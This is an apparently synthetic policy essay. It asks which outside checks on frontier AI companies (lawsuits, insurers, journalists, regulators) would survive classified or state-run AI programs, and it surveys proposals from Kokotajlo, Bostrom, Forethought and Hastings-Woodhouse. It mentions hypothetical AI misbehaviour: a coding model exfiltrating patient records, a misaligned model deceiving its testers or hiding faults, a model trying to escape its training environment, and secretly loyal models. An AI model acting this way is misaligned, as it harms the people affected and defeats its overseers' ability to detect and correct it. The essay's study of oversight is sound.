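# Which checks on AI companies would survive in a secret state program

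## How a company is held to account, and what a state program changes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small group of American and Chinese companies builds them. The American companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. Most of what restrains these companies also restrains other businesses. People they injure can sue, customers can leave, insurers can refuse cover, and regulators can fine them.

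Governments want the same models for intelligence, cyber operations and war. A government that buys, directs or builds them has legal powers that no company has. It can block lawsuits against itself, classify the record of its own conduct, and prosecute people who reveal it. A state program is frontier AI work that a government runs, owns, compels or buys under classification. Some checks on companies may still work on such a program and others may not, so each needs to be tested separately.

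### Seven channels and four steps

An accountability channel is a way for someone outside a project to penalize it for unsafe conduct. Seven such channels apply to AI companies.

| Channel | Who acts | Source of their power | What the company stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Injured people, state attorneys general | Courts | Damages, control over its internal documents |
| Insurers | Underwriters | Freedom to refuse or reprice cover | Cheap protection against large losses |
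| Customers | Businesses and individual users | Contracts, freedom to buy elsewhere | Revenue |
| Investors | Shareholders and lenders | Votes, freedom to sell | Share price, access to capital |
| Employees | Staff and former staff | Freedom to quit, legal protection for some reports | Scarce skills, confidentiality |
| Journalists | Reporters and editors | Legal protection for publishing | Reputation |
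| Regulators | Public agencies | Statutes | Fines, permission to operate |

Any of these channels has to get through four steps before it makes a project safer:

1. Knowledge: someone outside the project learns of the conduct.
2. Power: that person has legal standing (the right to bring a case) or some other means of acting.
3. Cost: the action takes something from the project that its managers want to keep.
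4. Response: the cost changes what the project does next.

Suppose a company sells a model that writes and runs computer code. Its managers are behind schedule, so they drop a test that would have caught the model working around password controls. A hospital installs the model, and one night, during a routine job, it copies patient records to an outside server. The hospital's technicians find the transfer in their own logs, and US health privacy law requires the hospital to tell the patients, so both have knowledge of what happened. Both also have power, because the hospital has a contract and the patients have a claim in court. The hospital's lawyers obtain emails about the dropped test. The company then faces the costs of a settlement, a higher insurance premium, and orders cancelled by two other hospital chains. Its board compares these costs with the few weeks the test would have taken,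 and responds by restoring the test.

The chain could fail at any step. If the hospital keeps no logs, nobody learns what happened. If the settlement is small relative to the company's revenue, the managers may pay it and keep skipping the test, and outsiders will have trouble finding out.

The channels also depend on one another. In the example, the insurer and the other hospitals act only because the lawsuit made the facts public. Employees and journalists seldom penalize a company much themselves; they mostly supply the information that plaintiffs, customers and regulators then use. A government that cuts off information therefore disables more channels than one that removes any single actor's power.

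### Four arrangements between company and state

How far a state can interfere with those steps depends on how it gets the work done. In the simplest arrangement, a firm sells to the public. The hospital case is an example, and all seven channels are at least open.

A firm working under classified contract keeps its shareholders, staff and public products, but part of its work happens on government networks that outsiders cannot see. If the same coding model, running on a military intelligence network, copied files to the wrong place, the technicians who found the transfer would hold security clearances and risk prosecution if they told a reporter. The people whose data leaked might never hear of it, and the only customer able to cancel would be the government.

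A third arrangement is a firm compelled or part-owned by the state. The state can compel a firm through a statute such as the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets a US president direct private firms to serve national defense. State ownership has lately become common in the United States. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, from early December 2026, reports a Cato Institute count that ranges from small mineral and magnet firms to the chipmaker Intel, in which the government holds 10%. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven objected that "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams". Ownership could weaken the regulator channel in this way, because an agency that fines a part-owned firm lowers the value of the government's own shares. It affects the other channels less. Intel still has private shareholders and commercial customers, and anyone it injures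 can still sue it.

In the last arrangement, the state runs the laboratory itself, owns its computers and models, and employs its researchers. Such a laboratory has no outside shareholders who could sell their shares, and probably no insurer. The American nuclear weapons laboratories are close to this, though contractors manage them for the government. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that the Pentagon historically either built critical technologies itself or tightly controlled their production, whereas private firms with global shareholders now develop frontier AI.

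People often use "nationalization" for everything beyond the first arrangement. The word properly means that a state takes ownership, and ownership is a poor guide to which channels survive. The US government owns a tenth of Intel and leaves nearly every channel open there, but it may close most of them at a classified contractor in which it owns nothing. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the word and proposes asking who has custody of a model, who controls access to it and who decides on its release. One company can also be in several arrangements at once. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to the public while its models run on secret military networks, so the arrangements describe pieces of work more accurately than whole companies.

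### Immunity, secrecy and war

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. The United States has consented to some suits, most importantly for injuries through the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which has large exceptions. Immunity breaks the power step, because a victim who can prove what happened may still have no case. It also weakens the cost step, because when the government consents to a suit and loses, the money usually comes from a general federal fund, and the officials who ran the program may not be affected.

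Classification is the legal restriction of information to people who have a security clearance and a need to know it. The US system has three main levels, which the German broadcaster DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. Classification keeps outsiders from learning what a company has done, and because the channels of accountability depend on one another, weakening one weakens others. An insurer cannot price a risk that it isn't allowed to examine, and an investor cannot mark down a company for an accident that never becomes public. Some people inside the program still know what happens. A cleared engineer who learns of a skipped test can usually report it to an inspector general or a congressional committee with its own clearances, but the check then depends on what those few people do.

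A secret state laboratory has the protection of both secrecy and immunity from suit, which do not always come together. A public agency that runs a model openly may be immune from suit, but reporters can still write about its failures and voters can punish them. People can in principle sue a classified contractor, but they may lack the facts to do so.

In wartime, a government also has emergency powers that let it override a firm's refusal to cooperate. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the American railroads in December 1917. These powers have limits. When President Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so.

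Judges also tend to defer to the military on questions of fact. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that military necessity justified excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Almost forty years later, in 1983, a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction after researchers found that government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports contradicting the army.

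Public tolerance of secrecy is harder to measure. People at war generally accept that a government cannot publish its plans, and an employee or reporter who exposes a failure risks looking disloyal, so a disclosure causes less outrage than it would in peacetime. War also affects the response step, because officials who believe an enemy is close behind may decide that stopping to fix a dangerous system is riskier than continuing.

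### Where matters stand in December 2026

Most American frontier developers now work under the first two arrangements at once. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The stated purpose was to build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks, for warfighting, intelligence and office work.

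The public learned much more about those contracts fourteen months later, and only because The Intercept filed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described the more than 400 pages the outlet obtained, many of them heavily redacted. Under the 2025 agreements, the companies built prototypes that became the basis of the AI tools now on the Defense Department's classified networks. The pages included one contract covering OpenAI's classified deployment, but The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent contracts for the other companies.

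On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives no contract values and describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use". The companies' AI systems go onto networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Level 6 handles secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

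The department also runs an unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million of its personnel used in its first five months. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini there on August 31 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Anthropic is the exception. The Pentagon cancelled the company's military contracts after a dispute over limits on use, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an account in the Romanian daily Adevărul that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera. A Pentagon official had said by September that about 90% of classified work had already moved to other vendors, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The company's ties to the intelligence agencies may have outlasted the contracts. The National Security Agency was using Anthropic's most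 capable model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to June press reports cited by The Cairo Review.

Even members of Congress have had trouble learning the terms. In a July 6 letter to the defense secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that the department was expanding its use of AI, including in the war in Iran, but had given no details of the eight agreements beyond the phrase about lawful use. She asked for the full contract language and whether it was the same for all eight companies. She also asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public.

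OpenAI said in a statement published on July 8 that its defense contracts do not permit mass domestic surveillance or the direction of autonomous weapons, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders have very little contract text to check this against.

There is no public evidence that any state runs a frontier laboratory itself. Abu Dhabi's government funds an institute that trains its own Falcon models, but they have trailed the leading American and Chinese systems. In China the state steers private labs through model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review found no formal seizure of a lab in either country as of mid-2026, and no evidence that Chinese labs had become deeply involved in military industry. A secret laboratory could exist without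 public evidence, though the chips and electricity that frontier training needs are hard to hide.

### Control by degrees

Whether governments will take over AI companies is disputed. On one view, called "soft nationalization", the state gradually takes control and may never need to take ownership. The Cairo Review describes a likely sequence for the United States. The government first requires reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then attaches conditions to risky releases, and later moves to classified development and priority claims on a lab's capacity. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis strikes. A sudden takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that no government could settle quickly. China's government has even less reason to seize its labs, since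 it can already direct them and a takeover might drive away the researchers who make them useful.

Public shareholding in AI companies is so far only talk. In June, Trump spoke of making the public partners in the companies, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. A month later, Moon (2026) relayed a Financial Times report in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated 5% government stakes in the leading firms.

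Barnett and Scher (2025) take seriously a sharper break. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, their research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a "US National Project" in which the government itself races to build advanced AI and to establish control over it worldwide. They compare it with a "Light-Touch" world much like the present one, and write that they have seen no credible account of how that world stays stable. Both camps expect governments to become more involved, but they differ on whether the involvement ends in one central project.

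The record of 2025 and 2026 fits the gradual account better. Prototype contracts came first, then classified networks, then an executive order in June 2026 that invited labs to give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days of voluntary testing. But this record is short, and the pace could change. The Cairo Review lists four triggers for a faster move: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. It cites Mythos, which Anthropic held back from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws, as an early version of the first.

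If control does come gradually, legislators may never vote on it, and a channel could close without anyone outside noticing when. Around the time of the June order, the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public Anthropic model, because officials believed they had learned of a way around its safeguards. They gave no evidence or specifics. Anthropic said the problem was limited, and nobody outside could tell which side was right.

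## The case that moving AI work into the state removes its checks

Several AI researchers and policy analysts argue that government control would make advanced AI more dangerous, because fewer people would be in a position to catch a program's mistakes. Much of their writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches the best human experts at any mental task. Their main safety fear is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. None of them sets out the whole argument at once. Put together, and at its strongest, it runs as follows:

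1. A private AI firm answers to many parties that do not take orders from one another: rivals, shareholders, customers, courts, staff, reporters and regulators.
2. A secret program shuts most of these parties out, so a few insiders judge whether its systems are safe.
3. When the government is a partner in the program, the officials who would normally police it share its aims and would share the blame for its failures.
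4. When the program has no rivals, hardly anyone outside it has both the skill and the motive to expose its errors.
5. Small groups working in a hurry tend to overlook errors in their own project, and a misaligned system may hide them.

If frontier AI moves into a secret state program, people will take longer to find its errors, including misaligned systems, and will correct fewer of them.

### One project or several

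The premise about rivals comes mainly from *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note by the research organization Forethought. Merging Western AGI projects could ease the competition that pushes labs to move fast and neglect safety, but Forethought thinks the gain might be small, because teams inside one project could still race each other and regulation could restrain several labs without a merger. Rivalry also gives labs reasons to examine each other's models, to publish safety research so as to look responsible, and to build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference.

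Merging AI labs into a state program could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead, and a longer lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own labs. A government that had justified a merger as the way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

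Forethought mainly objects that a single project would concentrate power. A single project would probably work more closely with the White House than any one of several projects would, because there is only one president. The public would get worse access to the best AI, because no competitor would push the project to sell it. Insiders could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and fewer outside experts would be able to notice.

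A government could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or by barring the project from political lobbying. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A monopoly could drop a rule about access and lose nothing right away, because its customers would have no rival to switch to.

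The better argument for merging is information security, which here mostly means keeping thieves from copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks, and the government could require strong security at several labs without merging them. Forethought suspects a merger would protect weights better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the resources to keep trying.

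Forethought's firmest claim is that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good. Its best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad", but it says this could be wrong if only one project can be made secure, or if regulation cannot slow competing labs. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing.

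The note compares one project with several, rather than public projects with private ones. A private monopoly would also have no rivals, and a government that ran two competing laboratories would keep some of the benefit of competition.

### The president as a party to the secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in April 2025 in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expected the leaders of the first AGI project to lengthen that gap while using the system to build stronger ones. He thought they would fear a public backlash, competitors who might race harder, and officials who might shut them down.

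Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system was safe. An equally small group, made up of company leaders and a few executive branch officials, would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House even if its leaders have bad intentions. Suppose they don't, and an engineer reports that the newest model is deceiving its testers. The president learns about the danger and the secrecy at the same time, and he may close the project. Suppose instead that the leaders went to him a year earlier, told him that China must not get the technology, and asked for help with security. When the engineer comes forward, Kokotajlo writes, the president's first thought will be "Traitor!" The White House can then help to discredit the engineer. The president lacks the expertise to judge the technical claim, and he has a reason not to consult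 outside experts, who might leak.

Kokotajlo adds that probably no other part of the government could stop the project against the president's wishes. His own example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, counts against this. Its leaders hid it from Congress, which had the power to act, partly because they feared that Congress would cut off the money.

Kokotajlo argues that secrecy is worse for AI than for most dangerous work because some AI failures stay hidden. When a rocket explodes, its engineers know that their simulations were wrong. A misaligned model that is more capable than its testers may behave well until nobody can correct it. He thinks the most likely result of secret training is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is safe.

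He wants companies to publish their best internal test scores and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He also wants them to publish a safety case, a written argument that the system is not dangerous, which employees could criticize freely. He thinks this would reveal little to China, whose spies would probably know most of it already, and he points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

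Kokotajlo says he is not confident in the argument, and is even less confident in the remedies. One reader replied that publicity could lead to a government takeover, because officials who understood what a company had built would seize control of it.

### Bostrom's case for ordinary company law

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of superintelligent AI, proposes an alternative to a government project in which one or more corporations build AGI and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. One version has three classes of share, carrying one, ten or a thousand votes each, and might cap any single country's holding at 20%.

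The company's home government would still regulate it and could block an unsafe product, but would promise not to nationalize it. To make that promise harder to break, the company could, for example, put data centers in several countries, and foreign governments could hold digital keys that would let enough of them, acting together, shut down the company's computers.

Bostrom prefers property and company law because courts and businesses already rely on them. He thinks they may hold up better under pressure than an institution invented for AGI. Influential people who own shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. A nationalized project would need only the government's approval, whereas in his model the company and the government hold "a kind of dual veto". The company would also be part of civil society, which he considers more transparent than a project "run by the security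 state".

He also disputes the assumption that a government project would represent people better. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a US national project would leave the other 95.8% without ownership or influence. He compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has an equal share) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership and 0.96 for a US national project, even if every American had an equal say in it. These figures concern who would profit and vote, and they do not show that a small shareholder would hear about a failed safety test.

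Bostrom concedes that an AGI company would be an easier target for seizure than a defense contractor such as Lockheed Martin, because the AGI company might earn enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame it for lost jobs. He also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly. The government might then need its own representatives inside the company, or a board that monitors it continuously.

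That closeness would weaken the independence his model relies on. Two vetoes also give no protection when both holders want to go ahead, as the company's leaders and the president do in Kokotajlo's scenario.

### The free-market and civil-liberties version

Free-market groups in Washington also oppose state control, but mostly because they fear a president would use power over AI companies to reward friends, punish critics and control what people can read.

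Adam Thierer makes this case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). He objects to government ownership, including "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. He cites OECD reports that political interference in state-owned firms blurs responsibility and weakens accountability. He also cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He argues that a government with similar influence over an AI company could pressure it over what its models tell people.

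In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) of the Cato Institute extend DeHaven's objection to AI companies. A government that owns part of the companies it regulates is like a referee with a stake in the teams. They expect start-ups would feel pressure to hire lobbyists and seek favor with officials. Their colleague Juan Londoño, writing in October, is more concerned with powers that the executive already uses without owning anything. A president can declare a model dangerous and have it withdrawn. No specific statute or threshold limits him, and he does not have to publish his reasons, so the company has little to challenge in court.

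Londoño's main example is the restriction the government imposed on Anthropic in June through export controls. The restriction also covered a second model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since said that the government would probably use such controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Londoño fears that a president could do the same to a model he considers "too woke".

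Someone worried about misalignment may want the government to have the power to withdraw a model overnight, while Londoño sees that power as a means of censorship. The two camps also propose conflicting remedies. Kokotajlo wants the government to require public reporting from AI companies, whereas Thierer warns against review procedures, licensing and compliance mandates. If lawmakers followed Thierer, they would keep AI out of state control but also weaken regulators' power over private firms.

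Some critics outside the free-market camp also object to unexplained executive action. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency. They note that the government lifted the June restrictions within weeks through informal negotiations. They also cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes.

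### Which premises need a state

The argument combines three changes that can happen separately: outsiders can no longer see the work, the government becomes a party to it, and rivals disappear. The table shows where each one applies.

| Arrangement | Outsiders cannot see the work | Government is a party to it | No rivals remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretive private firm | Yes, for unreleased models | Only if it brings officials in | No |
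| Firm under classified contract | Yes, for the classified part | Yes, as customer | No |
| Part-owned firm selling to the public | Mostly no | Yes, as shareholder | No |
| State laboratory alongside private firms | If classified | Yes | No |
| Single secret national project | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the country |

AI work can also be kept secret without the state. Kokotajlo's scenario begins inside a company, and Bostrom lists disclosure rules and whistleblower provisions among the reasons leading AI firms may prefer to stay off the stock market. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* illustrates the risk of underreporting with two incidents from 2026. One, in May, involved RubyGems, a library of shared software, and the other, in June, was a breach of an Australian government health portal. Both came to light only later.

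Companies are also holding back models that their own staff distrust. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their strongest internal models cannot be safely released, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI leaders beg* (2026). The public learned this because Axios reported it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed part of the account.

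A firm can keep a secret on its own, but a state can keep one more firmly because it can prosecute people who leak it. Some governments hid nuclear accidents for decades. Classification therefore strengthens the secrecy premise.

The premise about the government as a partner depends more on involvement than on ownership. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the president owns no shares, but his knowledge and approval of the project are enough. When the government does own part of a firm, as it does with Intel, outsiders may still be able to see the firm's failures.

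The premise that rivals would disappear fits current American policy least well, because the Defense Department signed its classified-network agreements with eight companies. But competitors would have more trouble testing a model that runs only on a secret network than one sold to the public, so secrecy can stop rivals from checking each other's models even if they all stay in business.

Another weakness is in the opening premise that a firm answers to many parties, because few of them could detect misalignment. Customers see the products a company releases, and shareholders and courts mostly react after harm has happened. The people best placed to find a hidden fault early are staff, rival researchers and outside scientists with access to the model. A state program that let independent scientists test its models might catch more faults than a firm that let in nobody. Kokotajlo estimates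 that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, but he gives no evidence that detection would improve in proportion.

The argument also depends on how well companies behave without the state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper that compares ways to govern frontier AI, accepts that a national project would concentrate power and could undermine democracy. But it also rates companies as less secure than states and finds their safeguards against misuse insufficient. It favors a partnership between companies and a US-led group of allied governments, which it expects to be more secure than a company but less secure than a national project.

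## The case that a state program would answer to the public better than a firm

People who favor public control mostly doubt their opponents' assumption that a private AI firm already answers to many outsiders. Some want the state to own the companies because citizens can vote out a government but not a chief executive. Others care less about ownership than about a project's rules on who must be told of a danger, who can stop the work, and who can overrule them.

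### Taking the companies into public hands

Some AI researchers say their products might kill everyone. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) writes that people with "no visibility into the labs" cannot tell whether the danger is real or a sales pitch ahead of a stock market listing. He also doubts that the companies want strict rules. By his account, a draft bill that Anthropic is promoting would let regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. He treats this as permission to do harm below the threshold. That is a harsh reading, since a limit on blocking models in advance does not by itself stop victims from suing afterwards.

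In a November follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls control of AI a "sovereignty question" and wants the government to use the Defense Production Act and pay the owners nothing. But directing firms under the act is different from confiscating them, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Because the act's powers belong to the president, the White House would gain control first, and Congress and the courts would have to establish their checks afterward.

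Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, offer a more developed plan, which would apply only if the two companies failed financially. They think a company's internal promises do not last. The founders of both firms feared corporate control of AI, and both firms have governance structures that in theory put the mission ahead of profit, but Schneier and Sanders believe investors now come first.

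One proposal would split each AI company in two. The research side would become a public agency like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress, which already manages about $200 billion of research and development. The data centers would become utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on fees. The agency could publish its models and limit the computing power it uses for training. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

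Such an agency might well be easier to hold to account than a company. Outsiders could examine its models, and Congress could cut its budget. But these advantages depend on the agency being open and civilian. Schneier and Sanders also want it to stop pursuing AGI, which would leave it with less that a government might want to classify. Their argument does not apply to a secret military laboratory.

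Sam Altman has given the idea some support from inside the industry. In a question session on X in February 2026, he said "It might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this did not seem "super likely", according to Wilkins's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. He also said that unelected company leaders should not have as much power as an elected government, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*.

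Altman had reasons to sound deferential that night. He was defending a new Pentagon contract that he admitted was "definitely rushed", and he said he had moved quickly to calm the military's dispute with Anthropic. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) reported that the dispute had raised the prospect of the government nationalizing a lab. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that he also pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal. If a company can keep such a pledge, it is a check on the state that a government laboratory would lack, because the laboratory would have no separate owner who could refuse.

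According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026), Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to talk about government intervention to shift their legal liabilities, for example over copyright, and to steady their finances. Palantir sells software to governments and businesses, and Karp predicted that many of its clients would sue the two companies "unless a process of nationalisation takes place". He was guessing at their motives, and neither OpenAI's Altman nor Anthropic's Dario Amodei had used the word "nationalisation" in the proposals Il Foglio describes. Karp's legal point is stronger, because a takeover that brought state immunity could end lawsuits just as plaintiffs were about to test the companies' conduct.

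Other proposals stop at part-ownership. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pay a one-time 50% tax in stock. The socialist magazine Jacobin has published both sides of the left's argument. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further than Sanders. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that companies build AI to cheapen labor and concentrate power, and that a new owner would not change this. A similar objection applies to safety, because a government that wants the best model before its enemies get it has much the same reason to skip a test as a company that wants to beat its competitors.

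Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, prefers small, non-voting public stakes in AI companies, which would give citizens a share of the profits and the companies some legitimacy. But, like the Cato analysts, Kalash worries about a government regulating companies it partly owns. He wants a separate fund to hold the shares and the companies to remain fully liable for harm. Under those conditions a firm would answer to the same outsiders as before, and the public would gain income but very little control.

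### Rules for a central project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has brought AGI development under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should. The government might not need to nationalize any company to do this. It could use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept defense contracts and to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. How far a president could go without Congress or the courts is disputed.

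She proposes seven safety features.

| Feature | What it requires | Who takes part besides the technical teams |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Reports at regular intervals, at each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability | Board, selected officials, auditors, risk team |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can stop a training run; longer pauses need senior approval | Board; the president can also order a halt |
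| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve large training runs and risky internal uses | Congress, which gives the board its authority |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team tests the safety methods; another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Possibly a special inspector general |
| Geopolitics division | Tracks rival countries' progress and plans for crises | Possibly a Defense Department office |
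| Verification project | Develops ways to check that countries obey an AI treaty | A national laboratory, perhaps foreign partners |
| Automated research plan | Limits how much authority AI systems get and how far they speed up research | Board |

Hastings-Woodhouse says that semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance informed this list. She does not give the number of experts, their names or the questions, so readers cannot tell how far the experts agreed or whether any had worked in a classified program. The precedents she cites support the list better than the interviews do.

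Suppose an engineer sees a model trying to break out of its training environment. She asks a designated colleague to stop the run, and he does so at once. The project has kept him away from the model so that it could not talk him out of stopping the run. Within about an hour, she sends her reasons to the auditors and the risk team. If they find the threat credible, the board and a senior official hear of it a few hours later. Training can resume only after the technical team gives the board a written safety case and a supermajority accepts it. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to stop the production line. A saboteur in the project could stop training only briefly, because a longer halt needs senior approval.

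A state AI program's accountability to the public would depend heavily on its board. In 1945, a panel of four Manhattan Project physicists advised the government's Interim Committee on nuclear policy, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Many of the project's scientists disagreed with the panel about using the bomb on Japan, and their written protests did not stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse models the AI board's membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from one party. But the Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, so she would have Congress give the AI board binding authority, as it gave the commissioners who regulate nuclear power plants.

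A single project also has an advantage over competing firms, because it can apply one set of limits to all its work. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy lets the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer overtakes it.

The project would still have foreign rivals. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had led the Manhattan Project to take risks, including a small chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the officials who track China from the people building AGI, so that the builders could not exaggerate the threat to justify haste. She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more capable than today's. If the project followed its own rules, it would probably have to stop, but a government that had created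 it to win a race might change the rules instead.

### Sharing control among governments

One remedy is to give other governments a say. Forethought, which leaned against merging Western projects in a 2024 note, explores this in *AGI and World Government* (2026). The paper considers a case in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government.

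In a company, AGI would obey either the chief executive or the board and shareholders. The chief executive might deceive the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if he did not, a small number of large shareholders would hold power over everyone else. Democracies have long practice at governing political power, which company law was not designed to do. Forethought also expects that the government would step in anyway, and that a hurried takeover would be worse than a planned one.

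But Forethought concedes that a company is the least likely kind of project to gain such power, because its own government can watch and seize it. A government project has no such restraint at home. Forethought therefore wants several democracies to run the project together, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It says these points make a multilateral project more attractive but do not settle the matter.

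Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty, modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give a model or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders, so the United States could block a major decision but could not pass one alone.

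The treaty would also put half the data centers outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. If the engineering proved feasible, each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless six of them cooperated. Bostrom's plan for a shareholder-owned company has similar controls but leaves the company in private hands.

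Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University favors a looser arrangement, a US-led allied partnership, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The partnership would start with a pilot project, expand if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. He expects it to be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by technology companies or one state. His argument rests partly on cost. He estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could need as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which almost no company could afford. He says the case would be much weaker if better algorithms made training cheap.

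The pilot would give governments evidence before they committed. Absorbing the other projects would remove the rivals that Forethought's earlier note relied on to expose mistakes. Neither plan requires the partners to tell the public what they find. Partner governments would be outsiders to one another, but voters in every partner country might still know very little.

### The security argument and its price

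Many supporters of state control care less about accountability than about keeping AI from China. Harris and Harris (2025) make this case at length in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at every task. They run Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, and interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators.

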